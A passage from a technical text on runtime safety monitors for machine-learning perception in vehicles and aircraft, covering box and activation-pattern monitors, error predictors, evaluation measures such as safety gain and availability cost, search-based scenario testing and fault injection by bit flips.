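| Box with a margin of 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.53 |

The margin, here an arbitrary 0.02, prevents alarms for inputs just outside the recorded range. An input that produces the values (0.53, 0.47) is outside the original box but inside the widened one, so the monitor accepts it. An input that produces (0.46, 0.58) raises an alarm because the value of neuron 2 exceeds 0.53.

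The monitor always uses the box of the class that the network predicted. In the example, the other class has a box from 0 to 0.04 for neuron 1 and 0.27 to 0.39 for neuron 2. If the network assigned that class to an input with the values (0.40, 0.48), the monitor would raise an alarm, although the same values are normal for the first class.

A box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the training inputs form two separate groups, one box around both includes the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort each class's values into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.

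They use only training inputs that the network classified correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this restriction in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had outlying values that enlarged the boxes. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with hardly any loss of precision.

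For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues build the boxes from the values belonging to each correct detection. A missed runway, or a missed pedestrian in a car park, produces no detection, so there are no values to compare with a box. Like a confidence threshold, this monitor can flag doubtful detections but cannot find objects the detector misses.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a coarser method that records only whether each neuron is active (above zero). Each correctly classified training input gives a pattern of ones and zeros. A new input raises an alarm if its pattern differs from every recorded pattern of the predicted class in more than a permitted number of neurons. The table shows the results on validation images of digits and traffic signs. The traffic-sign monitor covered only stop signs. The last column is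 the product of the two before it.

| Images | Neurons that may differ | Flagged images | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Flagged errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 0.82% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 0.19% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 3.33% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.50% |

Loosening the monitor made its alarms more precise but caused it to miss more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the images. The strict monitor caught about 69 per cent of these errors and the loose one about 16 per cent. Because false alarms matter less during development, a team may prefer the strict setting, even though it flags 766 of 10,000 images.

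### Predictors trained on past errors

The monitors above learn only what normal operation looks like. A team with enough labelled data can instead train a second network on the component's successes and failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys several such predictors for object detectors. One uses the detector's internal features to predict whether its mean average precision on an image will fall below a set value. Another checks individual locations in the feature map, the grid of internal values that corresponds to regions of the image, for objects that the detector has probably missed. Monitors that rely on boxes and confidence thresholds can overlook these objects.

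Such a predictor needs many examples of errors, but a well-trained network makes few on its training data. Guérin and colleagues' network, for example, made only 127 errors in 50,000 images. Developers can use errors from other labelled recordings, which they must then leave out of the final test, or create errors by degrading the images.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, took the second route for a network that reads speed-limit signs:

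1. They chose influences likely to affect the network, here haze and blur, and wrote functions that imitate them.
2. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 datasets and 102,750 images.
3. They measured the network's accuracy on each dataset.
4. They labelled each dataset by what the car could safely do: drive normally (accuracy above 70 per cent), drive more slowly (40 to 70 per cent) or stop driving itself (below 40 per cent). There were 15, 7 and 3 datasets in these groups.
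5. They mixed the images and set aside a fifth for testing.
6. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.
7. They tested it, and it was correct for 92 per cent of the images.

Always choosing the most common label would have been correct 60 per cent of the time. The random split also made the test easier, because the training data contained other versions of the test photographs. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by never putting images of the same runway in both the training and test sets.

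The labels limit what the monitor can learn. Every image in a dataset has the same label, whether or not the network read the sign correctly. The monitor therefore estimates how much haze and blur affect the network in general. A sharp image of a sign that the network misreads because of a sticker would count as normal. A team that wants to find individual errors should label each image by whether the component's output was correct.

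These monitors, except for predictors that use only the image, need access to the network's internal values or confidence scores, which a supplier may not provide. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) avoids this need by forecasting the whole system's safety margin from the component's outputs and the operating conditions.

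### What a high alarm rate suggests

During development, a monitor's alarms can help engineers decide what data to collect next. If the monitor often flags images from inside the ODD, the training data may not cover well some of the conditions the component has to work in. The flagged images show what those conditions look like.

An alarm rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the runway example, if the normal range for each of four image properties excludes 1 per cent of the training images, the OOD check can flag up to 4 per cent of those images. The strict stop-sign monitor raised too many alarms. It flagged a third of its validation images, although the network misclassified only 3.27 per cent and nothing suggests that the images came from a different source than the training data. A box monitor never flags a correctly classified input from its own training data, so measuring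 the baseline on that data would make it too low. Engineers therefore need to measure the baseline on separate images from the same source.

Suppose a monitor for the parking system flags 5 per cent of such images. On new recordings it flags 6 per cent of the frames from ordinary lanes and 30 per cent of those from exit ramps at dusk. The higher rate on the ramps is a reason to inspect the flagged frames from there. If most of them show headlights reflected in wet concrete, the team knows what to record and label next, and can check on a few hundred labelled frames whether the detector makes more errors in those conditions.

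The evidence for this reading is partly theoretical. Henzinger and colleagues argue that false alarms occur only while the boxes are still growing, so they indicate a need for more training data. When they also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes, the false alarms disappeared, and the monitor still detected unknown classes about as well as before. This was expected because the monitor accepts every correct prediction on inputs that went into its boxes. The experiment confirms that the original data did not cover the full range of normal values, but it does not show that the network would have made fewer errors with more data. In their 2018 study, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the development team could treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the data have changed and the network may need an update, but they do not test such an update. Dario and colleagues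 also name incomplete training data as a possible reason for a model's fragility on unusual images inside the ODD.

Rahman and colleagues' survey describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. Researchers used filters based on knowledge of the scene to find false positives from a robot's pedestrian detector, then retrained the detector on them. The detector performed better the next time the robot travelled through the same place. The filters did not use the network's internal values, so the experiment supports the general practice of collecting flagged errors more than it supports any of the monitors above.

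A team can also misuse the flagged images by adding them only to the monitor's reference data. The alarms would stop, but the detector's performance on those images would not change. Engineers should retrain the detector first and then rebuild the monitor.

### Checking for the features a model relies on

Most internal monitors detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), by Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, describes a monitor that checks for particular features inside the network. The researchers wanted a way to follow guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output.

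Valentin and colleagues' model finds the four corners of a runway. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. These numbers have no clear meaning individually, so Valentin and colleagues used the K-SVD algorithm to find 512 recurring directions among them. These directions serve as the model's features, and each patch is approximately a combination of at most eight of them.

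Some features should relate to the runway and others to the style of the picture. The dataset, LARDv2, has images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. Valentin and colleagues calculated how often each feature appears in each source, then classed the half whose rates varied least between sources as content and the other half as style. In the examples they inspected, content features responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style features to things like rendering artefacts.

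About 82 per cent of the model's reliance, a measure of how strongly features influence the predicted corners, fell on content features. This share doesn't explain the model's accuracy, because a version trained from scratch had nearly the same share, 80 per cent, but a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The classification also depends on the four sources differing in every aspect of style. If all of them mostly show clear skies, a feature that responds to clear skies would count as content.

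For the monitor, Valentin and colleagues summarise each image by the patches that most influence the predicted corners. They then record which features are present in this summary and calculate

p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j)

where a_j is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They require b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. An image therefore counts as outside the model's scope until enough of the right features are present. Training set most of the weights to zero and left 34 features on average, 78 per cent of them content. With these alone, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

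That result comes from an easy test. Valentin and colleagues took sections of the same images with all four runway corners cut off, so that no answer could be right, and used them as examples outside the model's scope. The test shows that the monitor can recognise whether the runway's corners are in view, but not whether it can detect an error on an image that does show them. The model does make such errors. A minority of difficult images raised its mean error to 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, and errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

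The word "scope" also has two meanings here. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as all inputs on which its output is correct, whereas Valentin and colleagues define it by the presence of the features the model relies on. The definitions disagree in the middle two rows of this table:

| Image | Relied-on features | Output | In scope by features | In scope by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
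| clear runway, all corners found | present | right | yes | yes |
| clear runway, one corner 20 pixels off | present | wrong | yes | no |
| worn markings, all corners found | mostly missing | right | no | yes |
| corners outside the picture | missing | wrong | no | no |

For a runtime monitor, the misplaced corner matters most, because the aircraft would use a wrong position without warning. During development, the worn markings also matter, because the model may have found the corners through a shortcut, such as a colour typical of one image source, that could fail at another airport. Comparing the output with ground truth would reveal the misplaced corner but not the shortcut. Developers could also use the missing features to decide what data to collect, in this case more images of worn runways.

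### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

Guérin and colleagues' main objection to OOD detection is that it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than model errors. Models make errors on inputs that closely resemble their training data, and they often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. Suppose a recording has 900 familiar frames with an error rate of 5 per cent and 100 unfamiliar ones with an error rate of 40 per cent. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the 100 unfamiliar frames, so it would catch 40 errors, miss 45 and raise 60 false alarms.

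They tested this by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which is possible when the experimenter knows where each image came from. They used two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including unknown classes, altered images (such as blurred ones) and images manipulated to deceive the network. For unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most tests, and it did worse on the other kinds. The miss rate for unknown classes would probably be higher in recordings where unknown objects are rare, because errors on familiar inputs make up a larger share there. In the tests, every image of an unknown class counted as an error, and the perfect detector caught all of these.

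The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. As Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80, 55 and 38 per cent. Nothing in the images determines which step makes them out-of-distribution. The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of actual errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A team that chose a monitor by its published out-of-distribution results could easily pick the wrong one. Li and colleagues argue that better scoring methods or larger networks cannot fix the problem, because training only on known classes does not push a network to learn what sets other inputs apart.

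The objection is convincing when the goal is to find errors, and engineers can easily act on it during development. They can use their labelled recordings to choose the monitor that best predicts errors, instead of comparing monitors by their OOD results.

Measuring familiarity is still useful for finding gaps in the training data. If a detector handles all five frames of a snow-covered car park correctly, the team has learned little about its performance in snow, and an OOD alarm is a reason to collect more such frames before relying on the result. A check that reads only the images also stays valid when engineers retrain the detector on the same data, but they have to rebuild an OMS monitor after each retraining because it is specific to one version of the model. Rebuilding a box monitor is quick. Henzinger and colleagues needed just under three minutes on average on a laptop for images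 of digits, mostly for clustering, although a large detector would take longer.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor will not flag errors on familiar images. To find them, a team can label a random sample of the unflagged frames. If the sample contains many errors, more data of the same kind may not help, because the cause is more likely to be wrong labels, objects too small for the camera's resolution or classes that look alike than a lack of data.

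## Measuring whether a monitor can be trusted

Every monitor misses some errors and flags some correct outputs. A team has to run the monitor on labelled recordings to count how often each happens. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) turn these counts into three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

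### Three measures and their assumptions

The general definitions use two scores. S rates how safe the events that follow an output are, and M rates how much progress the system then makes with its task. Averaged over all test inputs,

safety gain = S(component with monitor) − S(component alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect component) − S(component with monitor)

availability cost = M(component alone) − M(component with monitor)

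Both scores depend on what the whole vehicle does next, which evaluators can rarely calculate exactly. In the simplest approximation, S is 0 if the output is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the output is correct and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. For n inputs, this gives

safety gain = errors caught / n

residual hazard = errors missed / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

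The first two always add up to the component's error rate. Safety gain divided by the error rate is the monitor's detection rate (recall), and availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is its false alarm rate.

An evaluator who uses the simple formulas has to state the assumptions behind them. One is that every error is equally dangerous, even one that never affects the vehicle. Others are that every correct alarm prevents harm, and that a false alarm reduces availability but never safety. The formulas also treat each frame separately, as if an alarm had no effect on later frames. The test data must represent the ODD as well, and the evaluator has to justify that separately.

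Guerin and colleagues used a simulated emergency brake to test how much these assumptions matter. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars while a disturbance such as smoke, sun glare or noise affects the camera image. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or a box appears implausibly. Scored frame by frame, the monitor did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored the outcome by whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept moving. Without the monitor, 15 per cent of the 53 runs ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented only about four of these, or half. The monitor also reduced driving time by 80 per cent, because the first alarm ended a run.

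A false alarm can reduce safety. In another of their examples, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site and the monitor rejects doubtful ones. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers counted site by site, but 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone finally chose with and without the monitor, because rejecting a safe site can leave the drone with a worse option.

During development no vehicle reacts to the alarm, so the simple counts are closer to what engineers need. Safety gain is then the share of frames in which an alarm leads engineers to a real error, and availability cost is the share they inspect without finding one. Residual hazard is the share with errors that the monitor misses.

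### What happens to the alarms when the component improves

Suppose a detector is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 labelled frames. A monitor flags 1,200 frames, and 900 of them contain an error. Its detection rate is 45 per cent and its false alarm rate is 3.75 per cent (300 of the 8,000 correct frames). The team then improves the detector until it is wrong on only 200 frames, while the monitor's two rates stay the same.

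| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an error | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 900 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 1,100 | 110 |
| False alarms | 300 | about 368 |
| Safety gain | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Residual hazard | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Availability cost | 0.03 | 0.037 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 75% | about 20% |

The monitor is no worse at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones, but it has fewer errors to catch and more correct frames on which it can raise a false alarm. This base-rate effect applies to any check for something rare.

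Before the improvement, engineers found three errors in every four images they opened. Now they find about one in every five. Picking frames at random would find one in every 50, so the monitor is still worth using. A team can mix frames with known errors into the review queue to test whether reviewers still recognise real errors among so many false alarms.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.3 per cent, a twelfth of its old value, to bring the share of correct alarms back to 75 per cent at the same detection rate. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer errors. Retraining the detector will probably change both rates anyway, because it changes which errors the detector makes.

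In operation, the base-rate effect can make a monitor worse than none. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task when they predict failure. If a share p of attempts fails, the monitor pays off only while its false alarm rate stays below

p / (1 − p) × detection rate × cost saved per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

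In one set of tasks, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the highest acceptable false alarm rate was only about 3 per cent. For a real monitor, which caught 88 per cent of failures but caught them late, the limit was 1 per cent. Its actual rate was 7.25 per cent. These monitors track a robot's actions, not its perception, but the formula applies to any alarm that interrupts a task.

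### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare an ODD check, an OOD check and an OMS monitor on the same runway detector. They trained a small YOLOv5 network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images from outside the ODD. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7, and an image as an error if it contained a false detection or a missed runway.

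The detector reached a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781. Without a monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202, meaning about a fifth of the images contained an error. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Every test image contains one runway, so a recall of 0.781 implies an error in at least 21.9 per cent of images.

Dario and colleagues did not compare their monitors with random alarms, but their figures allow the comparison. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images a monitor rejects. The last column shows the safety gain that random alarms would achieve on the same share of images, which is that share multiplied by the error rate.

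| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

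Together, the monitors rejected 48 per cent of the images with errors, at an availability cost of 0.311. They rejected 41 per cent of all images, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Only the OMS monitor clearly beat chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random alarms would. The ODD and OOD checks each caught only five to ten more of the 2,212 images than random alarms would, a difference that could be due to chance.

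This comparison is a little unfair because the ODD check is meant to reject images from outside the specified conditions, even if the detector handles them correctly. But on this test set, the check would give an engineer almost no help in finding the detector's errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain (0.097) is close to the sum of their separate gains (0.127). Three independent sources of random alarms would add up in much the same way, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the monitors respond to different causes. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors leave availability too low for safety-critical systems, and the figures support this.

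In a second experiment, they disturbed the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the ODD check could not react, and they tested only the other two.

| Disturbance | Images with an error | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
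| none | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| brightness, mild | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD check caught every error under severe brightness and severe noise, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such disturbances are rare in practice. Under medium frosted blur, 39 per cent of the images contained an error, but only 31 per cent of the check's alarms were correct, so random alarms would have been correct more often.

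Under severe noise, only 36 per cent of the OMS monitor's alarms were correct, even though 82 per cent of the images contained an error. This is probably because the monitor cannot flag a missed runway, so its alarms fall on images where the detector still found something. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD check first and the OMS monitor on the remaining images. A development team can therefore use the OOD check to identify a batch of disturbed recordings, but may have to label a random sample of the batch to learn what the detector gets wrong.

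### How an evaluation can mislead

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined how the choice of threshold affects the results. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and deliberate attacks. The thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the same threat as the test images, even though the two sets shared no images. Results obtained this way depend on the team knowing in advance what will go wrong. Thresholds tuned on the eight other threats performed the same as or worse than thresholds set on ordinary images alone, depending on the metric used for comparison.

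A threshold can behave differently on new data even without a new threat. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned their monitors to a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. On held-out data, one monitor's rate rose to about 7 per cent and another's to 26.5 per cent.

Counting every unfamiliar input as an error also makes a monitor look better than it is. In the runway experiment, the OOD check rejected 81 per cent of the mildly brightened images. If every brightened image counted as an error, the check would have a detection rate of 81 per cent and no false alarms. But 71 per cent of its alarms were false when compared with the detector's real errors, and random alarms would have done about as well. Guerin and colleagues point out that this way of scoring does not depend on the monitored component at all. The monitor would get the same score if the detector were always wrong.

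A high detection rate also means little without a baseline. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes for missed road users in a corridor ahead of the vehicle. The detector missed at least one road user there in 15.25 per cent of the 6,019 test frames. A simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score is low, flagged 98 per cent of these frames but also 99 per cent of the others. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score.

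Their own monitor, which tracks the detector's internal values over several frames, reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 for a version that uses one frame. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with misses, it had to flag 76 per cent of the frames without them. Engineers would then inspect 79 per cent of all frames and find a miss in 18 per cent of them, hardly more than in a random selection. A threshold that catches half of the frames with misses is more practical for development. It flags 28 per cent of all frames, and 27 per cent of those contain a miss.

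As early as 2021, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* found that the overall accuracy of data-based monitors tended to be as bad as that of a random classifier. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also reports two trained monitors that did no better than a random one, with safety gains of 0.185 and 0.193 against 0.202. The fuzzy monitor that the paper proposes had a very low availability cost of 0.014, but its safety gain was only 0.018. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the misses that would lead to a collision with a stopped car, although the test data contained only about ten such frames. In the main comparison, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47, so some of the figures must be wrong or come from different frames.

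On some test sets, a monitor can succeed for a trivial reason. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Similarly, if all of a detector's errors came from night recordings, a light meter would score very well as a monitor.

A large number of frames can make a detection rate look more certain than it is. If the 2,000 errors in the worked example were independent, the detection rate of 45 per cent would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. But errors often come in runs, and the monitor may flag or miss a whole run together. If the errors came from only 40 such runs, the margin would be about 15 points. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues treated variants of the same task as one group, their confidence interval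 for a monitor's extra cost more than doubled in width.

Wrong labels matter more as the component improves. Suppose that in 100 of the 10,000 frames the detector correctly reports a pedestrian whom the labellers overlooked. The evaluation counts these frames as errors, but the monitor correctly raises no alarm on almost all of them. With the original detector, this lowers the measured detection rate only from 45 to 43 per cent. With the improved one, the rate falls to 31 per cent, because a third of the counted errors are labelling mistakes. Rechecking only the monitor's false alarms biases the rate upwards, because it uncovers errors that wrong labels had hidden in flagged frames but not in unflagged ones.

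### Checks an assessor should ask for

An assessor can ask the team for:

- the number of errors caught, errors missed, false alarms and correct outputs accepted, for each important condition in the ODD as well as in total
- a written definition of an error, with the reasons for treating all errors as equally dangerous or for weighting them
- a list of the drives used for training, for setting the threshold and for testing, with no drive in more than one group and at least one kind of disturbance that occurs only in the test
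- the false alarm rate measured on the test drives, next to the rate the team aimed for
- the results of random alarms at the same rate, and of a trivial check such as image brightness or the number of objects
- confidence intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling whole drives instead of single frames
- a second, independent labelling of a random sample that includes both flagged and unflagged frames
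- the share of correct alarms to expect at the current detector's error rate, if the test used an older version
- for a monitor that will also run in the vehicle, simulated runs of the same scenes with and without it, scored by collisions and unnecessary stops

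## Generating scenes and hardware faults that provoke errors

Even a perfect monitor cannot reveal a weakness that no test triggers, so engineers provoke errors. They search a simulator for difficult scenes, or they change numbers inside the network to imitate a hardware fault. Both methods run on a computer, so engineers must then check whether the real vehicle would fail the same way.

### Searching for a dangerous scene

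In the parking project's test scene, one pedestrian blocks the car's view of another, who steps into the car's path. Each version of the scene is defined by a few parameters, such as the car's speed, the second pedestrian's walking speed, and how far away the car is when she starts to walk. There are too many combinations to simulate them all, so search-based testing runs only a small share and uses earlier results to choose which to run next.

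Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023), in *OpenSBT*, present the tool that the parking project used for this search. They demonstrate it on automatic emergency brakes, with an occluded pedestrian who starts to cross a straight road. The search works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses the parameters and their ranges. In the example for the CARLA simulator, the car drives at 1 to 22 m/s, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 to 3 m/s, and she sets off when the car is 0 to 60 metres away.
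2. The program draws a first group of scenarios from these ranges, for example 50.
3. The simulator runs each scenario and records the position and speed of everyone in it at every time step.
4. A fitness function turns each recording into scores. The example uses the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and the car's speed at that moment. Small distances and high speeds count as good.
5. The search algorithm keeps the best scenarios, then creates new ones by mixing their parameter values and changing some of them slightly.
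6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the time runs out. A separate criticality check then picks out the failures, which are the runs where the distance reached zero while the car was still moving.

This criticality check corresponds exactly to the parking system's safety goal.

With two scores, there is often no single best run. The invented results below show how NSGA-II, the algorithm in the CARLA example, handles this.

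| Run | Car speed (m/s) | Car's distance when she sets off (m) | Smallest distance (m) | Car speed at that moment (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 12 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| D | 1.8 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Run B came closer to the pedestrian than A and D, and at a higher speed, so it beats both. Neither B nor C beats the other, because B came closer and C was faster. The algorithm keeps B and C and might combine C's speed with B's starting distance, which could produce a collision.

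For the parking system's emergency brake, Sorokin and colleagues connected OpenSBT to another simulator, Prescan, and used a variant of the algorithm. DENSO's engineers also used the tool to compare several search methods and found that it made the comparison easier. The paper does not report how many collisions the search found or whether random testing would have found as many.

The results depend heavily on the engineer's choices. Sorokin and colleagues set the search ranges so that collisions could occur, and a search can't find failures outside its ranges. The share of runs that fail is not the probability of failure, because the search deliberately favours conditions like those that failed before. OpenSBT can describe the dangerous region with a simple condition, such as a car speed below 8.33 m/s in the CARLA example, but that condition partly reflects where the search sampled most.

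### Using a monitor's score to guide the search

A search guided by distance and speed misses many perception errors. If the detector loses the second pedestrian for three frames while the car is still 15 metres away, the smallest distance may not change, so the algorithm would not favour the scene. Users of OpenSBT can define their own fitness functions, so an engineer could add a monitor's score. For example, the search could look for scenes with many class changes, or with a high risk level from FuzzRisk, the monitor that compares the detector with a depth map. If one scene gives a risk of 0.4 and a variation gives 0.6, the search can favour the variation long before anything collides. Sorokin and colleagues did not test this kind of fitness function.

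A search increases the score whether or not the score is right. For example, FuzzRisk can mistake pillars for missed objects, so a search for high risk could produce views full of pillars in which the detector has made no mistake. High precision on ordinary recordings does little to prevent this. Suppose the monitor flags ten of 1,000 random scenes and eight of those flags are correct. If the search picks one of the two false alarms and generates 500 variations of it, nearly all of its results may be false alarms.

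In a simulator, the engineer can prevent this by using the monitor's score to guide the search and ground truth to decide what counts as a failure. But if ground truth is available, a measure such as 1 − USC, which reflects how much of each object the detector leaves uncovered, is usually a better guide to the detector's faults. The monitor's score is more useful for finding faults in the monitor itself. The engineer can search for high values of

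true risk − risk reported by the monitor

If the true risk is 0.9 and the monitor reports 0.1, the difference is 0.8, and the monitor has missed a hazard in the scene. Searching for strongly negative differences instead finds false alarms.

### Guided search against random testing

Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, provide the comparison with random testing that the OpenSBT paper lacks, though for a different task. They tested vision-language models that answer questions about a camera image of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Two of the models are prototypes from BMW.

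The tool ISU-Test describes each scene by 19 features and then renders it as an image. The features include the driver's height and expression, the position of a phone, the lighting, and whether there is a child seat. Because the tool sets these features, the correct answers to its twelve questions are known. The score starts at 1 and drops by 0.10 for a wrong answer about the seat belt or a child, and by 0.05 for one about a cola can. A genetic algorithm searches for scenes with low scores, while a second score favours scenes that differ from earlier ones.

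The table shows the share of generated scenes that counted as failures. At a threshold of 1.0, one wrong answer makes a scene a failure, while at 0.8 it takes several.

| Model | Threshold 1.0: search | Threshold 1.0: random | Threshold 0.8: search | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
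| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sorokin and Friedl report that guided search produces failure rates up to ten times as high as random testing, a figure that comes from Gemini at the threshold of 0.8. When any wrong answer counts as a failure, the search roughly doubles the rate at best, and it adds nothing for MoonDream2, a small open model that fails on every scene. Guided search helps more when failures are rarer, which is encouraging for testing a detector that is already good.

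A search that finds more failures does not necessarily find more kinds of failure. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing images by similarity. In question answering, random testing reached almost as many groups as the search did, so most of the search's additional failures were further examples of known problems. When the models described the scene freely, the search reached 86 per cent of the groups for Gemini, and random testing reached only 24 per cent. This evidence is weaker, however, because a description counted as a failure if it differed too much from a template, so a correct description could fail if it was worded differently.

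To check the rendered images against reality, Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three drivers and a doll for the baby. They included scenes that the lighter BMW prototype had passed and scenes it had failed. Three people who had not worked on the tool judged that all 53 photographs showed the same situation as the renderings. The prototype then answered the questions for both versions, and in 89 per cent of cases it was either right on both or wrong on both.

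Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real car. The 89 per cent agreement does not establish this, because it includes all the questions that the prototype answered correctly for both the rendered image and the photograph. Twelve questions about 53 scenes make 636 comparisons. If the prototype had answered 70 of them wrongly for the rendered image only, and everything else correctly, the agreement would still be 89 per cent, even though none of the simulated failures had recurred on the photographs. The useful figure would be the share of wrong answers on rendered images that were also wrong on the photographs.

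They also tried to make the renderings more realistic. Transferring the colours and blur of a photograph to them raised the agreement by 2.6 per cent. Image-generating models produced more photorealistic pictures, but sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera. The simulator's ground truth may then no longer match the image, which removes the main advantage of using a simulator.

### Flipping bits inside the network

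A detector can also fail on an easy scene if the hardware corrupts one of its numbers. Radiation, for instance, can change a bit in a memory chip from 0 to 1. Engineers imitate such faults by changing a number on purpose and observing the effect on the output, a method called fault injection.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, a tool that injects faults into networks written in PyTorch. It can change a weight, a number fixed in training, or a neuron's activation, which the network calculates for each image. Esen and Liao list the tool among the parking project's design-time monitors.

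The effect depends greatly on which bit changes. A common format uses 32 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the order of magnitude), and 23 for the digits. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.5.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| lowest digit bit | 0.50000006 |
| sign bit | −0.5 |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
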